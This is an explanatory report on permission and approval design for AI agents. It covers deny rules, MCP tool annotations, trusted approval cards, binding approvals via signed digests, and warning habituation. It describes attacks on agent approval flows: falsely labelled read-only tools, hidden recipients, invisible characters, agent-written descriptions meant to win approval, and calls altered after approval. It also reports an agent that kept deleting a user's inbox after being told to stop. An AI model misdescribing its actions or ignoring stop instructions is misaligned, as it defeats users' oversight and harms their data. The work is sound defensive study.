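Because deny rules are checked first, an allow rule can't make an exception to one. A user who denies every `aws` command (Amazon's cloud tool) can't allow only the one that lists files. This is inconvenient, but it prevents anyone from cancelling a prohibition by adding an allow rule somewhere else. According to the University of Vermont's staff guide to Claude Code, users cannot re-allow anything the administrator's managed settings deny. However, on a computer with no managed settings and no Team or Enterprise login, an add-on that Anthropic calls a "mod" can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

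The host enforces these rules, so they apply regardless of what the model has read or concluded. A written instruction to the agent only influences what it proposes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

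### Why command text is a poor guide to effect

A pattern checks the text of a command, which may not show what the command will do. A rule that allows `python` with any arguments lets the agent run any program it can write. The narrower-looking rule for `npm test` allows whatever is in the project's test files, which the agent may be able to edit. Other tools run further commands, and Anthropic warns that a general rule for one of these tools covers whatever command follows, including a deletion.

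A shell also accepts several commands on one line, or one nested inside another, so a host that checked only the start of the line would miss the rest. Claude Code splits the line into its parts and runs it without a prompt only if every part is allowed. If any part matches a deny or ask rule, that rule applies. Claude Code also prompts the user if it can't fully parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

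The shell then changes the text before running it, so a host that judges a command from its text has to predict everything the shell will do with it. The shell replaces variables with their values and expands wildcards into lists of file names, and a file name can happen to look like an option that deletes or overwrites something. For this reason, Claude Code asks about some commands, such as `find` and `sort`, when they contain wildcards, even though it normally treats these commands as read-only.

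If an allow rule misses an unusual way of writing a harmless command, the user gets an unnecessary prompt, but if a deny rule misses an unusual way of writing a forbidden command, the command may run. Under the rules above, a push written in a form that the deny rule doesn't cover could still match `git *` and run without a prompt. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The developer would do better to allow particular Git commands by name.

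Anthropic keeps finding cases that the matcher has to handle. Version 2.1.257 of Claude Code began checking files that a command reads through a redirection. Version 2.1.268 made deny rules written for a shortcut to a folder also cover the folder's real location. Version 2.1.290 began prompting for more forms of `ps`, which lists running programs, because some forms also print environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. These fixes make the rules more reliable, but they also suggest that a list of safe commands will always need further changes.

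A sandbox doesn't need to interpret a command's text, because the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits however the command is written. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish two settings that users can easily confuse: what the agent can access and when it must ask. A Claude Code user needs both because, according to the University of Vermont, the sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the agent's built-in tool for reading files.

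### How broad users' rules are

Many users have written allow rules broad enough to remove most of the protection. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers "essentially equivalent in practice".

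The announcement doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. On the first reading, 48 of the 49.5 percentage points are broad rules, and almost everybody who wrote a rule wrote one that permits arbitrary code. Even on the second, about 24% of active users had turned off prompts for commands that could do almost anything. Anthropic also says that "that share" is growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, but doesn't specify which share.

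According to the same announcement, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. The 62% figure combines very different choices, because "don't ask again" may cover only a test command. When a prompt offers to remember an answer, Claude Code shows the rule it would save, such as `npm test *`, and it omits the option if it can't show everything the rule would allow. This limit doesn't apply to rules that users type into the settings.

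Anthropic published these figures while arguing for its auto mode, and they describe one product. But people have a reason to write broad rules, because an agent that runs many small Python scripts produces a different command each time, and a narrow rule wouldn't match the next one.

Auto mode suspends these broad rules because a call that matches an allow rule normally runs before the automated reviewer can check it. If a rule such as "allow all Python" stayed active, the commands most capable of causing damage would skip the check. Anthropic drops rules for unrestricted shell access, for interpreters with a wildcard, and for package managers' run commands, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. It admits that any such list "will inevitably be incomplete".

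The suspension doesn't change the user's settings file, so the broad rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. A user who switches to manual approval for closer control over a delicate job would see no prompt for the commands those rules cover.

### Labels supplied by the server

With shell commands, the host at least knows which program the agent wants to run. With a tool from an MCP server, it has only the name, description and input schema that the server provides. MCP therefore lets servers attach annotations, which are optional labels that describe how a tool behaves. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four of them in a March discussion of what they can be used for:

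| Annotation | What it tells the host | Value if missing | What the host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | False | If true, skip the prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True | If true, show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether the host can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | False | If true, retry after a failure |
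| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside parties or content | True | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

A host that follows the pessimistic defaults assumes an unlabelled tool changes things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

Even accurate labels leave out a lot. An email tool adds a message without destroying anything, so its author could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false, but an email sent to the wrong person can't be taken back.

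A server's labels can also be deliberately false. Suppose an unfamiliar server offers a tool called `tidy_files` and labels it read-only. If the host relies on the label, it skips the prompt, and the tool may delete the user's files. Falsely labeling a harmless tool as destructive only adds a prompt, so an attacker gains little from it. A cautious host would therefore compare the treatment the label implies with the treatment it would give the tool without the label, and use the stricter of the two.

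Annotations from an unfamiliar server therefore have little effect. A host that applies the pessimistic defaults already assumes the worst, so a warning can't make it more careful. When developers first proposed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a flag that it couldn't trust, and another contributor, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each host decide how much weight to give it, based on what it knows about the server. In practice, according to Model Context Protocol, most hosts treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no further distinction. Somebody who installs a server to try it out may therefore also be accepting its claims about which tools need no prompt.

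Many servers don't annotate their tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers and found that 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. Of the 194 servers that offered tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 (17.5%) of the 1,856 tools in a different collection. Neither count measures whether the annotations are accurate.

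Finding the dangerous tools by other means is difficult too. For *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), researchers checked 40 randomly chosen code repositories by hand and found 319 destructive tools among 1,519. The study's automatic extractor flagged only 54 of the 319. It missed 131 entirely and found the other 134 without flagging them, often because developers register their tools indirectly.

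### Inferring labels from descriptions

A host could ignore the server's labels and produce its own. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and an MCP server and gives each tool's name, description and input schema to a language model, Claude Sonnet 5. The model labels what the tool does (for example read, send, spend or delete), what sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects anything beyond the user's environment. The user's rules apply to these labels instead of to tool names. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. If no rule matches or the model has low confidence in a label, the user gets a prompt.

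To test the labels, Yan had three people classify 120 tools. Yan used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. The model's full set of action labels exactly matched the human set for 69.0% of the test tools, and the main action matched for 90.0%. Agreement was 77.8% on data sensitivity and 86.9% on outside effects. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model might do better on an ordinary selection.

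The gap between 69% and 90% matters because secondary actions can be the dangerous ones. If a tool both sends and deletes messages but the model labels only the sending, a rule against deletion won't apply. Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action and found that 14% of the tools that should have been blocked got through, while 4% of the others were blocked by mistake. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The reduction was small because the model assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

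Simpler methods did worse than the language model. Searching for action words in the name and description matched the full set of labels for 43.3% of all 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the model. But when Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, it gave five of them different action labels on different runs.

The human labellers also worked only from the descriptions, without running the tools, so 90% agreement doesn't mean the model was right about how 90% of the tools really behave. Yan didn't test misleading descriptions either. A dishonest server could describe a tool falsely as easily as it could mislabel one, and the model would have no independent way to check. Yan concludes that the method isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

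### Sorting calls by risk

Labels are useful if the host treats different risks differently. To compare past sessions, Anthropic graded harm on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, because the user could undo it and it affected only the local workspace. Deleting rows from a company's live database scored 7, and leaking its entire source code scored 10.

A host needs something simpler that it can apply before each call. It could consider whether the action is hard to undo, whether it affects other people, and whether it involves sensitive data. If none of these is true, the call runs. If one is true, the host asks but lets the user save the answer for similar calls. If two or three are true, it asks every time. Six sample calls would sort like this:

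| Call | Hard to undo? | Affects others? | Sensitive data? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's README file | No | No | No | Run |
| Edit a source file under version control | No | No | No | Run |
| Search the user's mail for invoices | No | No | Yes | Ask, can save the answer |
| Delete a file that has no backup | Yes | No | No | Ask, can save the answer |
| Invite a colleague to a meeting | No | Yes | No | Ask, can save the answer |
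| Email the quarterly report to Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ask every time |

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can review the changes through version control.

Counting is crude because it treats a $5 purchase the same as a $5,000 one, so a host would also need limits on amounts. People can also disagree about the answers. In a check of 60 tools for *When Neither Side Confirms*, annotators disagreed about whether a tool was destructive in five cases, all involving actions they considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

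The last call in the table changes tier with its arguments, even though the tool and its labels stay the same. If the agent sends the quarterly report to the user's own address, nobody else is affected and the user can delete the message. The sensitive data is the only remaining reason to prompt, so the host could save the user's answer. The agent could send a "buy milk" note to the same address without a prompt. Adding Dana as a recipient of the report moves the call back to the top tier.

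MCP's annotations and Yan's labels can't cover this distinction, because both describe the tool and not the individual call. The host would have to read the `to` field and compare it with the user's own addresses. That is easy to program for a field with a known meaning, but much harder for a shell command. Claude Code's settings files accept rules for MCP tools only by name, so a user can allow `send_email` but can't limit the permission to certain recipients without writing a hook to inspect each call. The MCP group that works on annotations is considering whether to add ones that can change between calls.

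Risk also depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A mail assistant with both `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send` has all three, but the label on either tool can't show the combination. A host could track what the agent has read and, once a stranger's content has entered the session, ask about every call that could send data out, including calls it would otherwise run without a prompt. Model Context Protocol lists a draft proposal, written by staff at GitHub and OpenAI, for trust and sensitivity annotations that could give hosts some of the information they would need.

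## What the prompt shows and who writes it

When a rule sends a call to the user, the host has to show it in a form the user can read. In the earlier formula, *s* is the chance that the prompt truthfully shows what will run. The display can leave out or obscure part of the call, the agent can describe its own call misleadingly, or the call can change after the user approves it. These failures need different remedies.

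### When the display leaves something out

A tool call can be too long to fit in an approval dialog. An email call includes every recipient, the whole message and the attachments, and a file edit can run to hundreds of lines. The host has to shorten the call, and it may cut the part that matters. For example, if an agent is about to email the quarterly report to six people, the prompt may list them as "Dana and 5 others". That is accurate, but the user can't see that one of the five left the company last month. A scrolling dialog has the same problem if the user can click approve without seeing the end of the text.

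Formatting can also move part of a command out of view. Some characters take up space without displaying anything, and others change the order in which text appears, though both have legitimate uses. An argument's name can mislead too. If a tool has an argument called "Verified by", a careless layout could make its value look like a statement from the host.

Kodathala and colleagues found these problems in the MCP feature that lets a server ask the user a question in the middle of a call. In MCP's Python software kit, the server's message reached the host unchanged, including hundreds of invisible characters. The researchers also set up two payments, 10 to one account and 10,000 to another, that produced identical questions. Both payments went through once the host's side accepted. MCP's specification directs sensitive interactions to a separate web page, so the results apply to servers and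 hosts that use the ordinary form for such interactions.

A host can prevent most of this with fixed display rules. It can replace invisible characters with a visible marker, put quotation marks around values, and separate argument names from its own labels. It can also cut values off at a fixed length if it warns the user and lets them see the rest. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, already escapes invisible characters and limits length on its approval card for commands, according to the researchers' reading of its code.

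These rules make the display complete, but the user still has to work out what the call will do. A call can also look harmless on its own but complete a series of steps that the user had forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies this problem.

### When the agent describes its own call

Kodathala and colleagues showed the email with the secret blind copy, described earlier, to 15 language models acting as approvers, first on a card written by the agent and then on a card that trusted code had built from the call:

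| | Written by the agent | Built from the call |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | The boss | The boss and the outside address, both in the title |
| Warning | None | The email has two recipients |
| Arguments | Only those the agent mentions | All of them, including the blind copy |
| Agent's description | The main text | A box marked as untrusted |
| Models that refused | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

One model approved the agent's version because it matched the user's request exactly, then refused the other version because the user had not asked for the second recipient. Both decisions were correct given the information the model had.

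Trusted rendering means building the approval display from the actual call, with code the agent cannot influence. It also protects against unintentional omissions. In Claude Code, the model writes a short description of each shell command for the approval prompt. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) checked whether these descriptions named the file that the command touched. In 2 of 20 runs they didn't, although nobody had tampered with the agent's instructions. The check only compared words, so it can't show whether a reader would have been misled. A description can also name the right file but misstate what the command will do to it. The paper is a working draft, and Wang tested only one product.

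Misleading text can also come from a website. A browser agent sees buttons with labels that the page's author chose. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has one button, labelled "Save draft", but pressing it sends the money. If the host builds its prompt from the label, the user will see a request to save a draft.

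Their alternative is a card showing the recipient, amount and destination, which it reads from the form the browser is about to submit. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't alter it. Across 293 trials, including ordinary tasks, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no prompt, 72% with a prompt based on the label, and never with the card. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without any prompt.

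The zero depends heavily on how Irshad and colleagues simulated the user. Their simulated user refused every action that the card flagged as high-risk, and accepted harmless-looking labels unless they named an alarming action outside the task. The experiment therefore shows that the card exposed the attacks in the test set, but not how many real people would have noticed them.

### When the approved call isn't the one that runs

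Binding is the guarantee that the host executes exactly the action the user approved. Without it, a prompt that is complete and accurate when the user reads it can still fail to protect them. Suppose an agent prepares an email to Dana and pauses for approval. The host saves the unfinished run, and the user approves the email the next morning. If another program changed the saved recipient overnight, the host may send the email to someone the user never saw in the prompt.

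Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, which are software packages that developers use to build and run agents. They could measure binding in eight. In four of those, the action could change after approval:

| Runtime | Could the action change after approval? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No, it rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ |
| AutoGen | No, its code-approval feature runs exactly the approved code |
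| MCP Python SDK | No, the arguments stay on the server |
| Google ADK | Only if somebody can write to its stored sessions |
| LangGraph and Agno | Yes, they run whatever arguments are in the saved state |
| Pydantic AI | Yes, it takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI | Yes, a later hook can alter what an earlier hook approved |

The researchers rate the CrewAI gap as low in severity. To exploit the others, an attacker would need access to the saved run or to the interface that resumes it, which a hostile email wouldn't normally provide. A developer can close several of the gaps by resuming runs only from a trusted service. The audit doesn't cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. The researchers wrote test procedures for those products but didn't run them.

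An earlier report listed Agno versions up to 3.0.9 as affected, but the researchers could still change the action in version 3.1.3, the latest they tested. They also found that in five runtimes an approval could work twice if somebody returned the run to an earlier state, so an approved payment could be made twice.

Tying an approval to an exact call doesn't control everything the call sets off. Wang gave Claude Code permission to run one exact command, `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves a snapshot of the selected changes to a project. The project had a hook that added every changed file before each commit, a common convention. In 9 of 20 runs, the snapshot included a file of scratch notes that nobody had selected. In eight of those nine, the agent ran exactly the permitted command. The permission was a stored rule, but a one-time approval of the same command would leave the same gap.

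Wang then designed a token that ties an approval to the person, agent, session, tool, scope and expiry time, and to the arguments or the pattern that covers them. Wang replayed the runs and found that the token would have stopped only one of the nine, in which the agent had added a second command. In the other eight, the call matched its approval in every recorded detail. To protect the user in those cases, the host would have to determine what the hook does or show which files the commit would include.

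### A design that shows, signs and runs the same call

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design called Agent Step-Up to address both rendering and binding. It places a gateway, on a separate computer, between the agent and services such as mail. A call that needs approval goes through six steps:

1. The agent sends the call to the gateway.
2. The gateway normalises it, which means writing it in one standard form. For example, it puts email addresses in lower case and expands file paths. It rejects arguments that the tool doesn't define.
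3. The gateway stores the normalised call and computes a digest, which is a hash of the whole call. The agent receives only a reference number.
4. The user opens a page on their phone, where the gateway shows a card built from the stored call.
5. If the user approves, the phone signs a message containing the digest. It uses a passkey, a cryptographic key that stays on the user's device.
6. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored call.

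If *c* is the normalised call and *H* is the function that computes the digest, the user's phone signs a message containing

*h* = *H*(*c*)

and a call *c*′ may run under that approval only if *H*(*c*′) = *h*. Changing a single character of the recipient's address would produce a different digest, so the signature would no longer cover the call. If the agent submits altered arguments after the approval, the gateway refuses to run them. Normalising first ensures that harmless differences in spelling, such as a capital letter in an address, don't count as changes.

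The researchers used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that the binding holds under three assumptions. The first is that the user decides from the card's fields and not from the agent's text. The second is that only the phone's owner can register its first passkey. The third is that the page on the phone shows the card that belongs to the message it asks the phone to sign, which is necessary because a passkey signs the message without displaying it. When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The proof doesn't cover whether people read the card.

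Other designs bind approval to the action more simply. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes one that saves a snapshot of the whole call and resumes from it after approval. This is enough only if nobody else can edit the snapshot, and such editing was the remaining weakness in Google's ADK. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that normalises the proposed action and uses up a permission tied to it before anything runs. Irshad and colleagues check the recipient and amount again as the request leaves the browser, which catches a page that swaps the payee after approval but would apparently miss a change to the text of a message.

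### The precedent in payment law

European payment law already imposes a similar rule. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets standards for how banks and other payment providers check that a customer has authorised a payment. Its article on "dynamic linking" has four requirements:

- The payer is aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to that amount and that payee.
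- The code that the provider accepts matches the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The provider must also protect the integrity of the information it displays to the payer. The regulation therefore covers both how the payment is displayed and what the resulting code can authorise. If a customer approves a €20 payment to a bookshop, the code can't authorise €2,000, or €20 to somebody else.

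An ordinary one-time code has no such link, because the six digits are valid for whatever request they accompany. Kodathala and colleagues modelled Agent Step-Up on dynamic linking and extended it from two fields to every argument of a call. In their simulations, an agent that replaced the arguments after approval succeeded every time against ordinary codes and never against Agent Step-Up.

The extension is necessary because amount and payee describe most of what can go wrong with a payment, whereas an email can do harm through its recipients, text or attachments. No short list of fields would be enough for a shell command. The researchers also tested a card that showed only the payee and amount. A simulated user who read the main fields let 20% of attacks through on that card, compared with 6% on the full card.

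The regulation also has a rule for batches of payments, which resemble an agent's plan. When a payer approves several payments together, the code must be specific to the total and the payees, but the rule doesn't cover how much each payee receives. If a host let users approve a plan in the same way, the agent could change how the total is divided among the payees.

### How much the trusted card improved detection

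For the broader comparison, Kodathala and colleagues tested the 15 models, from nine companies, on 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones designed to look slightly suspicious. Each model also saw the user's original request. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests with only the agent's description and 98% with the trusted card. Every model improved, and the range of refusal rates across models rose from 13–52% to 90–100%.

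The gains depended on where the harm was visible. When the models saw only the agent's account, they never caught an extra recipient, a false description or hidden text, because the account contained no sign of them. They caught 96% of look-alike web addresses even without the card, because the agent had repeated the address. The card worked least well when the agent replaced a value with a plausible wrong one, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The models caught 88% of these errors, which an approver still has to notice even when the card displays them.

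The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the trusted card, compared with none when shown the agent's description. The researchers had used dummy text such as "report placeholder" for the body of messages, which the card showed and the agent's description didn't. The models gave this text as the reason for 88 of the 103 mistaken refusals. Without those, the rate would be about 2%. But real messages also contain odd-looking details, so a card that reveals more still gives an approver more to object to.

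The study had no human subjects, so the jump from 30% to 98% can't be used to estimate *r* for people. The same researchers also designed the card, the attacks and the harmless requests. They published their code and reported results unfavorable to their design, which makes the work easier to trust. But an independent team trying to defeat the card might find attacks that the 23 requests didn't include.

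A confirmation shown by trusted code on the agent's own computer did as well as one on a phone in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated user. The three exceptions came from an "allow similar" option that only the phone version offered, so the second device itself added nothing measurable. However, the researchers never attacked the computer's display, which is where a separate device should help. The phone also leaves a signed record that an outsider can check. For somebody approving an agent's emails at home, a well-built dialog on the same screen may be enough. A company that has to prove later who approved a payment has a better reason to require the phone.

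### Whether the agent should explain itself

An approval prompt built from the tool call shows what the agent wants to do, but not why. Suppose the agent asks to delete a folder called `build`. The arguments are complete, but the user can't tell from them whether the folder matters. If the agent adds that the next build will recreate the folder, the user has a reason to approve and a claim they can check. But this explanation comes from the agent whose action is under review. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its explanation will probably contain the same mistake, and if an attacker controls the agent, the explanation may be written only to win approval.

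Research on people who make decisions with AI advice supports both concerns. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) found that people and an AI together outperformed either one alone on every task, but that explanations helped no more than displaying the AI's confidence. One reason, according to a literature summary in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), is that people who saw explanations sometimes deferred to the AI without checking it. That would be a serious problem in an approval prompt, which exists to get the user to check.

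Vasconcelos and colleagues make the opposing case in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). The two results are compatible if explanations help only when they make the AI's answer easier to check or add something the person didn't know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a reanalysis of two experiments, is consistent with this. Explanations added little to what people could work out for themselves when judging the sentiment of a text, but all three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions when detecting deceptive text.

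On this view, "the next build will recreate this folder" is a useful explanation because the user can check it, while "this is routine cleanup" adds only reassurance. However, none of these studies tested approval prompts, and they involved AIs that are sometimes wrong, which is a milder problem than an AI under an attacker's control.

The safest option against a dishonest agent is to remove its explanation. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who believed the agent's text whenever it was shown. When the agent lied about its action, attacks succeeded 54% of the time on a card that included its explanation, the same rate as when the agent wrote the whole card. Without the explanation, the rate fell to 5%. But removing the explanation also prevents an honest agent from saying why it needs to delete a folder, so some users would refuse useful actions and others would approve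 actions without understanding them. In its literature summary, *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a systematic review that found under-reliance on AI to be more common than over-reliance, although this varied with context.

A host can instead keep the explanation and label it as untrusted. The label made no difference to the simulated user, which was designed to ignore it. For each of the 15 language models, removing the labelled explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions, so the models seem to have based their decisions on the call when they could see it. People could behave like the simulated user or like the models, and only a study with people can show which.

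The order of information might matter more than the label. Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), cite evidence that people decide better when they form their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. A prompt could show the call first and hide the agent's reasons until the user asks for them, as Agent Step-Up does by default. The effect may be weaker here, because the user already knows that the agent proposed the call.

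The host could also generate its own explanation. The card from Irshad and colleagues does a simple version of this without a language model, by checking whether the recipient and amount appear in the user's instruction. If they don't, the card attributes them to the web page and warns the user. This gives some of the missing context without relying on the agent. But the check mostly matches words, so it can raise false alarms. If a user asks the agent to "email this report to my manager", the manager's correct address could trigger a warning because it isn't in the request.

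A second language model could write a fuller account from the user's request and the normalised call, without seeing the agent's reasons. It would handle "my manager" better than word matching, but it could make mistakes, and text inside the call could mislead it, so its account should appear beside the call's arguments and not replace them.

The host may not need another model for the email to Dana. It could show the user's original request next to the full list of recipients and look up the address in the user's contacts. A line such as "Dana, listed as your manager" would explain the choice of recipient using information the agent didn't write, provided the agent can't edit the contacts. The host has no such record for the `build` folder, so the agent's reason is still worth showing there, below the call and marked as the agent's own.

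## How repeated warnings lose attention

A prompt that shows a tool call completely and accurately can still fail to protect the user, who may approve the call without reading the prompt. In the earlier formula, this lowers *r*, the chance that the user refuses a call whose harm is visible. One cause is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. Much of the evidence comes from browser and phone warnings.

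People habituate to warnings without choosing to. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* that the brain forms a model of a warning at first sight and compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the person pays less attention without being aware of it. Some of the lost attention returns after a break, an effect psychologists call recovery.

### Other reasons for clicking through

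Someone who instantly approves the command `git clean -f` may be habituated. They may also have learned that the agent's prompts are almost always false alarms, or expect that refusing will leave the task unfinished. They may even have read the command carefully without knowing that it deletes files.

A more striking prompt might get a habituated user to look again, but it wouldn't help users who approve calls for other reasons. For them, the host would have to ask less often about harmless calls, offer a safer way to finish the task, or describe the command's effect in plain words.

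The reasons people dismiss warnings also overlap. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings* that people who don't understand a risk may choose whichever option lets them keep working. Experts understand some warnings but dismiss them as unimportant.

A recorded click doesn't show why the person ignored the warning, and asking people afterwards helps only a little. In one laboratory study that Vance and colleagues review, 81% of participants ignored a download warning. Of these, 56% later said they had ignored it because they saw warnings every day, which could equally mean habituation or a reasonable belief that most warnings are wrong.

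### When ignoring warnings is rational

Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are not lazy, because the effort of following it every time is a far greater burden than the direct losses the advice prevents.

The same reasoning applies to approval prompts. If a prompt has probability *p* of being harmful, the harm would cost *L*, and reading the prompt costs *c* in time, then reading is worthwhile only when

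*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and the average loss is $100. Reading a prompt takes ten seconds, and the user values their time at $36 an hour. Even if the user never misses a visible danger, reading each prompt saves one cent on average but takes ten cents' worth of time. Reading would pay off only if the average loss exceeded $1,000.

This argument is strongest when users can't tell in advance which prompts matter. A host that asked only about calls with a higher *p* or *L* would give users a better reason to read each prompt. The calculation also leaves out losses to other people. If an agent emails a client's records to a stranger, the client suffers much of the harm, so approving quickly could be rational for the user but still bad overall.

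### How quickly attention falls

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to study how people respond to repeated warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time. In a longer article, *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), the same research group reports scanning 25 people and tracking the mouse movements of another 80 on their own computers.

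Vance and colleagues extended the imaging to five days to see whether attention recovered. Fifteen people spent about half an hour a day in a scanner, looking at 20 warnings that stayed the same and 20 that varied, each four times a day. An eye tracker counted fixations, the points where the gaze rests, and the average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but by the fifth day the scans no longer showed significant recovery.

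A person who only glances at a warning may still recognise it and refuse, so the same paper includes a field experiment that measured what people did. For 15 weekdays, students installed three apps a day on their own Android phones from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must always reject, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card.

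The analysis covers 102 students, who saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day. Students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. Among students whose warnings varied in appearance, the rejection rate fell from 87% to 76%.

The researchers' statistical model shows how small losses add up. For warnings with a fixed appearance, and leaving out the effect of overnight rest, it gives

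ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 2.082 − 0.027*n*

where *p* is now the chance that a student rejects a risky app and *n* is the number of warnings already seen. The chance is 89% at the first warning and 54% after 71, the average number of warnings per student. A day's rest roughly doubled the odds of a rejection, but this wasn't enough to stop the decline.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may simply have learned that the warnings didn't signal real danger. Vance and colleagues reply that students whose warnings varied had the same experience but stayed more careful. That is good evidence that habituation explains much of the 21-point gap between the groups. The 11-point fall among students whose warnings varied could have come from either habituation or learning that the apps were harmless.

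### Dialogs that look familiar

People can also be habituated to a dialog they have never seen. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to consent. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thought. Böhme and Köpsell suggested that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept such dialogs.

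Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this kind of carry-over directly in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019). They paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and animations. After each picture, a notice showed the participant's score and required a click to continue. A single security message replaced this notice after either the first picture or the fifteenth.

One of the messages was a location request that looked much like the score notice. The odds that people accepted it were 2.6 times as high after 14 notices as at the start, a rise from about 25% to 46% in the acceptance rate. Acceptance didn't rise significantly for messages that looked quite different, including one about saving a program. To check for fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead. People dismissed it no faster after 14 notices, so fatigue doesn't seem to explain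 the result.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) studied the question again, under the same title, with two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. They again found that habituation carries over, and that it does so less when warnings look different or require a different way of responding. Largely the same researchers worked on both papers, so an independent replication would add more confidence.

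An agent's first request to transfer money may already look familiar to the user if it appears in the same dialog box as fifty earlier requests to edit files.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

Habituation doesn't make every warning useless. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used statistics from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share them, covering more than 25 million warnings in May and June 2013. They counted how often people continued to the page:

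| Warning | Clicks needed to continue | Share who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, malware or phishing | 1 | About a tenth |
| Chrome, malware or phishing | 2 | About a quarter |
| Firefox, security certificate | 3 | 33.0% |
| Chrome, security certificate | 1 | 70.2% |

The warnings' accuracy probably explains part of the pattern. The malware and phishing warnings relied on a list of malicious sites that was almost never wrong, whereas certificate warnings often appeared because a legitimate site was misconfigured. The number of clicks doesn't explain the pattern, because Firefox's one-click malware warning stopped the most people.

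The gap between the two certificate warnings must have another cause, since both browsers were checking for the same kind of problem. The warnings had different designs, and the browsers also handled repeat visits differently. Firefox by default remembered a user's exception for a site, but Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. If someone visited the same misconfigured site ten times, Firefox would record one click-through and Chrome ten. Some of the gap may therefore come from counting one decision repeatedly, and some from Chrome users getting more practice at clicking through.

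Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often. But a fifth of the Firefox users who continued past a certificate warning also turned off the option to remember the exception, so at least those users chose deliberately.

Earlier laboratory studies had found warnings to be less effective, partly because of the laboratory setting. In one study that Akhawe and Felt review, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

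### How long the countermeasures work

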